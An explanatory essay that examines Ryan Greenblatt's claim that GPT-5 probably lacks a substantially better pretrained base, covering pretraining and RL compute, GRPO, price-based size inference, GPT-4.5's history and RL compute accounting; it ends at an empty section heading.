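# Why a new frontier model may not rest on a better pretrained base

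## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the claim about GPT-5

GPT-5 is a large language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Developers train such models in two main phases. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the text in a very large dataset. In post-training, they train it further to answer questions, write code and solve problems. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts at a task and is trained to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

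For most of the GPT series, a new number meant a bigger pretrained network. In the month of GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that GPT-5 probably did not have one. Greenblatt also took this as a hint about where OpenAI expected further improvement to come from.

### From text to a base model

A language model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are units of text such as short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. The parameters start out random. During pretraining, the developer feeds in trillions of tokens and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning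 on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in the text.

Flip the sign of that sum, average it over text the model has not seen, and the result is the pretraining loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | all the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, a token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, 2.30 if it gave a probability of 1/10, and 0 if it gave a probability of 1. A lower loss is better. Because the loss covers all kinds of text, it is the closest thing to a general measure of how good a pretrained network is.

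The cost of getting there comes in FLOP, short for floating point operations. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), explains one FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. A rule of thumb gives the total for a pretraining run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *UberWeb* (2026) notes that the formula should count only these active parameters.

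OpenAI does not publish these quantities for its recent models, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything about its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters. Its main pretraining stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens. The team followed this with "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of denser material, much of it mathematics, code and question answering, and then with training on another 100 billion tokens of long documents. The total was about 5.7 trillion tokens, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule above. The model produced by these three stages is called the base model, or base. The team needed about 47 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips to produce the base, and about 9 more for the first version of the finished reasoning model.

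### From a base to a usable model

A pretrained base model may well respond to a question with more questions, because exam papers list one question after another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes a base model as having "knowledge without behavior".

The usual first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict each response from its prompt. The loss is the same as in pretraining but is computed only on the response tokens. Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains the model to favour whichever of two answers a judge preferred. Reinforcement learning comes last, and when a program can check the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLVR.

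Lambert and colleagues started from Meta's released Llama 3.1 base models and did only the later stages of training. Their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 63.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, after supervised fine-tuning. Its score fell to 59.9 after preference tuning and rose to 67.3 after RLVR, with the same base throughout.

Checking answers with a program is appealing because the result leaves little room for dispute. The alternative is a reward model, a second network trained to predict what people would prefer, and its errors carry directly into the training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent coding model, gives this as the reason for using RLVR, noting that every prompt in the RL data had an answer that code could check.

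### One problem, sixteen attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's version of this procedure in unusual detail. The company's experimental model R1-Zero is a clean example because DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied RL directly to an existing base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. One of the problems in the paper is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, given that a > 1.

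The equation has one real solution, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, so that expression is also the sum. Squaring twice gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0, which has four real roots that add up to zero. Three of them do not satisfy the original equation, so an attempt that squares twice without testing the roots will give the wrong answer, 0.

A training step treats the problem like this.

1. The current model generates 16 separate attempts, called rollouts. Each contains a stretch of reasoning and then a final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. Sampling is random, so the attempts differ.
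2. A checking program compares each boxed answer with the stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It ignores the reasoning. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for keeping to the format, left out here.)
3. Each attempt gets an "advantage", its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
4. The training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of attempts with a negative advantage less so. A limit on the size of the change keeps one batch from pulling the model too far.

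Suppose four of sixteen attempts reach the right expression. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +3.9, so a correct attempt is reinforced more strongly when success is rare.

This scoring within a group is the central step of GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model was likely to do on each problem. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

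If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR, describes such groups as common. RL therefore needs a starting model that already gets a problem right occasionally, and the base largely determines which problems those are. *Checking the Checkers* also points out that GRPO reinforces whatever the checker accepts, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right expression gets the same reward as a sound one.

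Each step of DeepSeek's run used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the full 10,400 steps involved more than five million attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, counting one attempt per problem. The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base throughout, but someone who saw only the first and last scores might guess that the later model had a newly pretrained base.

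### What a new number used to mean

Such a guess would have been reasonable for earlier GPT models. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number version, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 67-fold, based on the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP that the forecasting essay *GPT-4 Predictions* cites for GPT-3 and Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Nearly all of that compute went to pretraining, so up to GPT-4 each new number came with more compute and a better base.

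That pace would be hard to sustain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a hundredfold larger model every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold every year. Still, the pattern led many people to take "GPT-5" to mean a network pretrained with roughly a hundred times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI thinks the model OpenAI released under that name probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year.

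### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that GPT-5 "probably isn't based on a substantially better pretrained model". Greenblatt called this "some evidence" that OpenAI thinks pretraining has weak marginal returns relative to RL. The post is mainly about when AI might automate AI research, and the claim is one sentence in a parenthesis on why progress might slow.

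The marginal return on compute is the improvement from adding one more unit. It can be low even when the average return has been very high. Pretraining gave GPT-5 nearly all its knowledge of the world, but another month of pretraining could still add little.

Written out in full, the inference has four steps, of which Greenblatt's sentence contains the first and the last.

1. GPT-5's base is not substantially better than the bases of OpenAI's earlier models.
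2. OpenAI could have built a substantially better one.
3. It chose to put its resources elsewhere, above all into RL.
4. So OpenAI judged that the marginal returns were higher there.

The argument infers what OpenAI believed from what it chose, so it depends on knowing what options OpenAI had. If OpenAI could not have finished a better base in time, the lack of one reveals little about how valuable OpenAI thought it would be. A month later, Epoch AI reached much the same conclusion as Greenblatt but gave more weight to time constraints. According to Epoch, RL and related methods did offer better returns at the margin. Epoch added that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, and that applying those methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too long or used too much of the compute OpenAI needed for experiments.

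Even if all four steps hold, they establish only what OpenAI believed while it was planning GPT-5. The company could have been wrong, or right only for the amounts of pretraining and RL it had then. Such beliefs can also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, The Next Web published *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*.

Greenblatt does not seem to have relied heavily on the argument, and "some evidence" is a fair description of its strength. When a commenter asked whether the post made too much of a single release, the reply on Redwood Research's site was that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". Greenblatt had set out the thinking behind it several months earlier in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), which observed that GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, the two models with the largest known pretraining runs, did not seem much better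 than models with far less pretraining, while returns to scaling up RL looked higher. The May post left open whether returns from pretraining were "mostly dead" or whether GPT-4.5 had not had good enough RL to show what its base could do. In a later comment, Greenblatt added that newer evidence, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, suggested that pretraining was still yielding returns.

### Four meanings of "no better base"

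The first step also hides an ambiguity. Someone who says that a new model has no better base than an old one could mean any of four things:

- **The same weights.** The developer took the old base off the shelf and gave it new post-training, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3-Base.
- **The same size.** The number of parameters has not grown.
- **No more pretraining compute.** The run that produced the new base used no more FLOP than the old run.
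- **No lower pretraining loss.** The new base predicts unseen text no better than the old one.

If two models have the same weights, they also match on everything else on the list. Models that match on one of the other items can still differ greatly on the rest. *UberWeb* tabulates two models with 8 billion parameters each. DatologyAI trained one of them on 1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, while Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 36 times as much compute.

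More compute and higher quality also don't always go together. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Allen Institute base that, like Olmo 3, had 32 billion parameters. It trained on 6.6 trillion tokens, so the Olmo 3 base had about 14% less training. The architecture hardly changed between the two, but the data changed a good deal.

| | OLMo 2 32B base | Olmo 3 32B base |
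|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Training tokens | 6.6 trillion | about 5.7 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Mathematics score | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| Code score | 20.5 | 39.7 |
| Science multiple-choice score | 75.3 | 74.5 |

Olmo 3's base is no better than its predecessor's when measured by size or compute, but its code score nearly doubled. It did worse on a set of medical exam questions (53.8 against 62.2). Some of the gain also came from moving material that once belonged to post-training into the base. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training.

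Greenblatt's May post cites an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, thanks to better architectures, training methods and data. At that rate, a developer could repeat an old run's compute two years later and get a clearly better base model, one that would earlier have taken nine times as much compute. Greenblatt also points out that some changes, such as a different mix of data or a longer context, can improve a model's performance on real tasks without lowering its loss. Loss per token also cannot be compared directly between models that split text into tokens differently.

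"Substantially better" in Greenblatt's sentence most naturally refers to quality, so pretraining loss is the closest of the four meanings. But the conclusion is about where OpenAI put its resources, and for that the relevant meaning is compute. Suppose GPT-5's base was no larger than GPT-4o's but was trained on many times more text. A user would notice the same speed and perhaps a modest gain in knowledge, and might report that the base had not changed much. The inference would fail, because OpenAI would have put far more compute into pretraining.

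Even training compute is not always easy to assign to a single model. Developers often train a small model on text that a larger one has written, and Epoch AI asks whether the compute used to train the large model should then count towards the small one. One commenter on Greenblatt's May post raised the possibility that GPT-5 may have learned in part from the outputs of GPT-4.5. If so, some of the compute from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's biggest pretraining run, contributed to GPT-5, whatever the size of GPT-5's own base model.

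## What released models reveal about their bases

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's parameter count, training data or training compute. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) gives prices, context lengths and dozens of test scores, but not the model's size. Outsiders have to infer these details from public information.

The table compares GPT-5 with four earlier OpenAI models. The prices, cutoffs and scores come from OpenAI, and the compute figures are outside estimates, mostly by Epoch AI. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in software projects. On that test, o3 and GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, and the other three did not.

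| Model | Released | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Knowledge cutoff | Estimated training compute | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 / $15, later $2.50 / $10 | October 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 33% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 / $150 | October 2023 | roughly 1–4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | $2 / $8 | June 2024 | above 10²⁵ FLOP | 55% |
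| o3 | April 2025 | $10 / $40, later $2 / $8 | June 2024 | above 10²⁵ FLOP | 69% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 / $10 | September 2024 | about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 75% |

"GPT-5" is also more than one model. In ChatGPT, a router passes each question to either a reasoning model or a non-reasoning one. OpenAI charges developers the same price for both, which suggests they are about the same size, but it has not confirmed that they share a base.

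### Price and speed

Larger models cost more to run, so a model's price is a clue to its size. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, published shortly before GPT-5 came out, the forecasting group AI Futures Project used prices to reconstruct how OpenAI's models were related. Its working rule was that models with similar prices are probably of similar size. By that rule, GPT-5 is about as big as GPT-4o, since it has the same output price and half the input price.

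GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per output token. The AI Futures Project inferred that GPT-4.5 was about five times as large, because price tends to rise faster than size. A larger model must run on more chips, which lose time passing data to one another. The group also suspected that OpenAI had added a markup to discourage heavy use.

A model's price can also change without any change in its size. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% and told customers it was the same model, served more efficiently.

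A low price doesn't even rule out a very large model. Suppose GPT-5 had a trillion active parameters, far more than most outsiders think likely. At two operations per parameter per token, reading a million input tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One of Nvidia's GB200 chips can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so at 60% of that speed it would need about 11 minutes. If a chip costs $3.20 an hour to own and run, reading those tokens would cost about $0.60, roughly half the $1.25 OpenAI charges.

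Generation speed has the same weakness. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, so a bigger model is slower on the same hardware. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can read about 27 terabytes a second. If the weights take up half a terabyte, the server can make at most 54 passes a second, each giving one new token for every request in the batch. A GB200 rack, with 72 newer chips, can read about 576 terabytes a second, so in principle it could match those 54 passes with weights more than twenty times as large.

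A model's size is hard to infer from its speed without knowing the hardware it runs on. Some users thought GPT-5 was too fast to be as big as GPT-4.5, and they were probably right, because the new racks that could have run a larger model at that speed were still scarce in the summer of 2025. But GPT-5.5 later produced tokens as quickly as GPT-5.4, even though it had a newly trained base and a higher price, according to The Next Web.

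### GPT-4.5, the large base that OpenAI withdrew

If OpenAI had a substantially better base to build on in 2025, it was GPT-4.5's. The model began as an attempt at GPT-5. *GPT 5*, a page of news about GPT-5, quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2024 on a project "officially called GPT-5 and code-named Orion". By then the project had run for more than 18 months and included at least two large training runs. Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Orion would be released as GPT-4.5.

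OpenAI's convention is that a full version number means about a hundred times the compute, so half a version number should mean about ten times. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, described the goal as "another 10x jump". No single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI had to train the model across several.

The hardware gives a rough check on the tenfold figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. In practice training gets much less out of a chip, and a rule of thumb from Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, is 30% of the peak. The calculation is then:

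low: 40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.3 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

high: 100,000 chips × 165 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.3 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 4 to 20 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, with 10 times near the middle of the range. The increase over GPT-4o was smaller, perhaps 2 to 11 times. Epoch expects the run cost a little less than the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4.

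GPT-4.5 got a cool reception, though Altman called it "a different kind of intelligence" and said there was a magic to it. The AI Futures Project credited it with deep knowledge of the world and a low rate of invented facts, but found that the much cheaper GPT-4.1 beat it on most benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 55% and GPT-4.5 scored 38%. GPT-4.5 was slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at about 70% against 66%.

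When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service. It did so in July, less than five months after the model went on sale there. As the AI Futures Project understood it, OpenAI withdrew the model to free up the chips it ran on.

This episode is the best-known evidence that returns from pretraining had fallen, but it is weaker than it looks. People compared GPT-4.5 with 2025 models that had newer post-training and, in some cases, heavy RL. It was a large improvement over the original GPT-4 of March 2023. OpenAI also never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, so Greenblatt's question of what that base could do with better RL remains open.

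### Estimating compute from the outside

Epoch AI used a different method for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in its list of large models, estimating their training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score. The final figure is the median across all available benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by hiding the compute of models it already knew about and estimating it from their scores. The average error was a factor of 2.2. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

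Estimating compute from scores gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, within the range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI uses in its study of OpenAI's spending. For GPT-4.5 it gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, well below even the low estimate from the hardware. A gap like this would be expected if GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its compute, because the method underestimates compute for such models. The hardware estimate is therefore more reliable here.

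The method does not work for reasoning models, because they also improve when they spend more compute on each answer. Epoch AI therefore gives no estimate of o3's training compute and says only that it probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, since OpenAI likely built o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

Epoch AI has a separate estimate for GPT-5, with a median of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate covers pretraining and RL together. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI divided the total, so Epoch lets RL compute range from 10% to 200% of pretraining compute. That range matters a good deal for the base:

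pretraining = total / (1 + RL as a fraction of pretraining)

If the rest of GPT-5's training used 10% as much compute as pretraining, a total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP leaves 4.5 × 10²⁵ for pretraining, a little more than the estimate for GPT-4o. If the rest used twice as much compute as pretraining, that leaves 1.7 × 10²⁵, less than half the GPT-4o estimate. In either case, GPT-5's base had far less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5's.

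OpenAI didn't disclose the number of parameters or tokens, so the median is an informed guess. The token count is less certain, because a model's price and speed give some indication of its size but none of how long it was trained. With 100 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb from the previous section gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-5 were a small model with 250 billion active parameters, it would have needed 300 trillion tokens to reach GPT-4.5's level of 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times as many as Qwen3-8B was trained on. This is possible, because developers can repeat their data several times, but it isn't likely.

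### Does GPT-5 still run on GPT-4o's base?

OpenAI may not have pretrained a new base for GPT-5. GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 might all be built on the network it pretrained for GPT-4o.

The knowledge cutoffs seem to count against this. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, GPT-4.1's and o3's in June 2024, and GPT-5's in September 2024. The AI Futures Project treated a different cutoff as strong evidence of a different base, and drew its family tree of models accordingly. The group guessed that the first version of o3, which OpenAI showed in December 2024, came from GPT-4o. The o3 released in April 2025 had substantially different scores. According to the group, OpenAI built this version on GPT-4.1, a separate model whose pretraining had gone well. GPT-4.1 was also cheaper, which under the group's rule about prices means it was smaller.

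Michelle Pokrass, who worked on GPT-4.1 at OpenAI, gave a different account on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*. Pokrass said that the two smaller of the three GPT-4.1 models came from new pretraining runs, while the standard one was a "mid-train" or "freshness update", in which OpenAI trained an existing pretrained model further on newer data. If so, a model can have a later cutoff without a new base, and the first of the two objections fails. Pokrass did not name the older model, though GPT-4o is the obvious candidate.

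*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence about whether models share a base. The researchers prompted a model to favour a particular animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model often came to favour the same animal, although the lists contained only numbers. The effect appeared when the two models had started from the same weights and mostly failed to appear when they had not. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed the preference to each other, but neither exchanged it with the smaller versions of GPT-4.1. Two networks of different sizes cannot start from the same weights, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-4.1 is a smaller model than GPT-4o.

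The case for a smaller GPT-4.1 is weaker. Its price was only 20% below GPT-4o's, a difference that better serving software could easily explain. The two versions of o3 did differ, but by the AI Futures Project's own figures, the December version used about 100 times as much compute per task on ARC-AGI, the puzzle test where the gap was widest. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. With that much extra compute, the gap in scores does not require a different base.

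Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new base. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that OpenAI might refresh an old base with new data, and would call the result a new base. That would be generous in terms of compute, given that Olmo 3's midtraining stage used less than 2% of its training tokens.

So GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 probably share a base. OpenAI's o3 probably uses it too, since it has the same knowledge cutoff as GPT-4.1 and, since OpenAI cut o3's price in June, the same price. GPT-4.1 and o3 also perform similarly at finding repeated requests in long documents. On a version of that test with up to 128,000 tokens, OpenAI reports 57.2% for GPT-4.1 and 55.0% for o3.

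GPT-5 scores 95.2% on the same test. Such a jump could come from a new architecture designed for long inputs, which would require a new base, or from late training on long documents, like the stage the Olmo team added after its main run. GPT-5's cutoff is three months later than o3's, but a second freshness update would explain that just as well as a new pretraining run.

The general argument that GPT-5 has a new base is that it came out 15 months after GPT-4o. By then OpenAI had plenty of compute, a base of GPT-4o's size was no longer very expensive to train, and it would be odd if the company had found no improvement worth a new training run. The evidence against a new base is that some of GPT-5's scores with reasoning switched off are close to GPT-4.1's. In OpenAI's launch charts, GPT-5 without thinking scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%. People who follow these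 models closely disagree about what these facts imply. One put the chance that GPT-5 uses GPT-4o's base at 4% to 5%, and another thought it probably does.

### Scores with reasoning switched off

Those scores seem to offer the most direct view of a base. RL teaches a model to work through a problem at length, so its performance without that working presumably reflects mostly pretraining.

A match within two points is weak evidence that two models have the same base, because later training can change scores by much more than that. If GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share a base, further training alone raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 55%, without long reasoning in either model. RL may also improve the answers a model gives without thinking. A developer training a cheaper replacement may even aim to match the old model's scores and stop once it does. It also isn't clear which model is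 being tested, since OpenAI notes that GPT-5 on its "minimal" reasoning setting is a different model from the non-reasoning one in ChatGPT.

Differences in model size show up less in benchmark scores when reasoning is on. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scores 74.9% and GPT-5 mini, which costs a fifth as much, scores 71.0%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which do not reason at length, score 54.6% and 23.6%. If a mini model can come that close to the larger model, GPT-5's six-point lead over o3 gives outsiders almost no evidence about whether its base is bigger.

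One reader of the AI Futures post suggested using factual errors to estimate a model's size, since a larger network can store more facts. RL seems to distort this measure too. When OpenAI tested the models on factual questions without search, 23.5% of o3's claims on one benchmark were wrong, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4.1 and 2.8% for GPT-5. If o3 and GPT-4.1 have the same base, post-training more than tripled the error rate.

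### Reports from inside and around OpenAI

Jerry Tworek, then a vice president of research at OpenAI, called GPT-5 "o3.1-ish", according to the notes for The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025). The remark fits a model that continues o3's line with more RL, but he could equally have been describing the size of the improvement rather than the base.

In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview published on 1 December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company had been "supercharging our pre-training efforts for the last half year" and building up "that muscle". That puts the start at about June. The evaluation group METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, so the model must have been nearly finished by early July. A sizable pretraining run takes months, so the renewed effort came too late for GPT-5. Chen had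 a reason to promote the effort, since Google had just released Gemini 3 and he was explaining why OpenAI could match it. Still, his admission is more believable because executives don't usually volunteer that they had to rebuild something as basic as pretraining.

The Decoder, citing a report in The Information, wrote that OpenAI had struggled to make progress in pretraining, and that while it was developing GPT-5, optimisations stopped working as the model grew. This supports the claim that GPT-5 does not rest on a much better base. It also suggests that OpenAI tried to build one, which counts against the argument that the company simply preferred RL.

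The most widely repeated claim came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centres. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, OpenAI's top researchers had not finished a "successful full-scale pre-training run" for a new frontier model that the company then "broadly deployed". The claim would be false without its qualifiers, because OpenAI certainly pretrained models after GPT-4o.

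"Broadly deployed" excludes GPT-4.5. OpenAI finished that run but sold the model only briefly and at a price few would pay. "Successful" may also exclude it, depending on the standard. "Full-scale" excludes the two small versions of GPT-4.1, which many developers used and which Pokrass said were new runs.

The sentence's implication for GPT-5 is less clear. GPT-5 is clearly a broadly deployed frontier model, so its base must have failed one of the other conditions. Either OpenAI reused an older base, or it trained a new one on a scale that SemiAnalysis would not call full. Patel and colleagues don't define the term or name a source. The sentence appears in an article about the strength of Google's chips, where it is used to show that Google had managed something OpenAI had not. SemiAnalysis is well connected in the industry and may have heard this from someone who knew, but readers can't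 check.

### Which kind of "no better base"

The strength of the first step in Greenblatt's argument depends on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with and which of the four meanings is intended.

GPT-5 is very probably smaller than GPT-4.5 and very probably had less pretraining compute. This is about as certain as outside evidence can make it. The evidence includes GPT-5's price and speed, Epoch's estimate, and the shortage of hardware on which OpenAI could have served a model as large as GPT-4.5 cheaply. These signs are not independent, since estimates of size rely on price and speed. But for GPT-5 to have had more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI would have had to train it on an implausible amount of text or sell it at close to cost.

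Of the four claims comparing later models with GPT-4o, "the same size" is the best supported, but only approximately. A factor of two in either direction would not be surprising. "No more pretraining compute" is plausible but less well supported, because a model of the same size could have trained on several times as much text without any visible sign. The evidence for "the same weights" is good for GPT-4.1 and fair for o3, while for GPT-5 the evidence for and against is close to even.

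Pretraining loss, the meaning of "better" closest to Greenblatt's, is the hardest to judge because only OpenAI can measure it. If the company trained a new base for GPT-5, that base probably had a lower loss than GPT-4o's even at equal compute. Epoch reports that efficiency triples each year, so 15 months of progress would be equivalent to about a fourfold increase in compute. That would be a real improvement, but a small one compared with the hundredfold increases between earlier version numbers.

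## How much compute labs spend on reinforcement learning

If OpenAI passed over a better base because RL offered larger gains, we would expect it to have spent its compute on RL, but it has never published how much it used. Other developers have disclosed some of their RL budgets, and anyone can roughly estimate the compute an RL run used from its settings. These figures are hard to compare because some developers count operations, others count chip-hours, and most leave out part of the work.

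### Counting the operations

The rule of thumb for pretraining, six operations per active parameter per token, needs an extra term for RL. Generating an attempt takes only the two operations of prediction for each token, and the developer then trains the model on the attempts at the full six. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on RL for hard problems, adds the two together:

RL FLOP = 2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

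Generating tokens and training on all of them takes eight operations per active parameter per token. Some versions of GRPO also compare the model with a frozen copy to keep it from drifting too far. Running the copy over each attempt adds two operations per active parameter per token, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes in its estimates.

Take a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining:

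pretraining: 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose its RL run has 2,000 steps, with 512 problems a step, 16 attempts at each problem and 10,000 tokens an attempt. That makes about 16 million attempts and 164 billion tokens:

RL: (2 + 6) × 32 billion × 164 billion ≈ 4.2 × 10²² FLOP

The RL run uses about 1.5% as much compute as pretraining, or 1.8% if the frozen copy is included. It is still large by the standards of early 2025, with about three times as many attempts as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. To use as much compute as pretraining, the model would have to generate and train on 11 trillion tokens, nearly 70 times as many as in this run.

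That is closer than it sounds, because the effects of the settings multiply. A model working as an agent on a long task might produce 100,000 tokens in one attempt. With attempts ten times as long and ten times as many steps, RL would use about one and a half times as much compute as pretraining. The formula would then give too low a figure, because it ignores attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier text. Attention accounted for only about 2% of operations in the pretraining run that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, but the compute it uses per token grows with the length of the text.

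Developers don't have to train on everything the model generates. If all the attempts at a problem fail or all succeed, a developer using GRPO can drop the group and avoid the six operations per parameter that training takes for each token, but generation has already used two. On very hard problems, generation takes most of the compute. If a model solves a problem about once in 1,000 attempts, generating those attempts takes more than 300 times as many operations as training on the one that succeeded.

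### Operations and chip-hours

Counting operations understates how much chip time RL takes, because chips perform far fewer useful operations per second when they generate text. In pretraining, a chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once, but during generation it has to reread the model's weights for every new token. A chip can generate many attempts together so that they share each read of the weights, but some attempts finish long before others, which leaves part of the hardware idle.

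*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives unusually detailed training timings for two small Cantonese models. For the model with 8 billion parameters, generation took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical step of the main RL stage, or 81%, but it accounted for only about a quarter of the operations if the team trained on every token. For the larger model, generation took 87% of the time. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384, and waiting for those took most of the clock time.

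The Beam team's chips ran at 21% of their peak speed during pretraining, or 18% after allowing for slow restarts. The usual assumption for RL is lower. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% of peak for pretraining. For RL, they assumed 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of these ranges imply that a chip performs about two to seven times as many operations in an hour of pretraining as in an hour of RL.

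Vladimir Nesov, replying to Greenblatt's claim about GPT-5, estimated that pretraining performs about four times as many operations per chip-hour as RL. On that estimate, a lab that gives the two equal chip time could truthfully describe its training as half RL by chip time or about one-fifth RL by operations. The run in the example above, at 1.5% of pretraining's operations, would take about 6% as many chip-hours.

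The ratio also changes as engineers speed up generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes generating RL attempts with weights stored in four bits each, so the chips have less data to read. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes adding a small network that predicts several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together. Both methods reduce the chip-hours RL needs but barely change the number of operations.

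### What DeepSeek has disclosed

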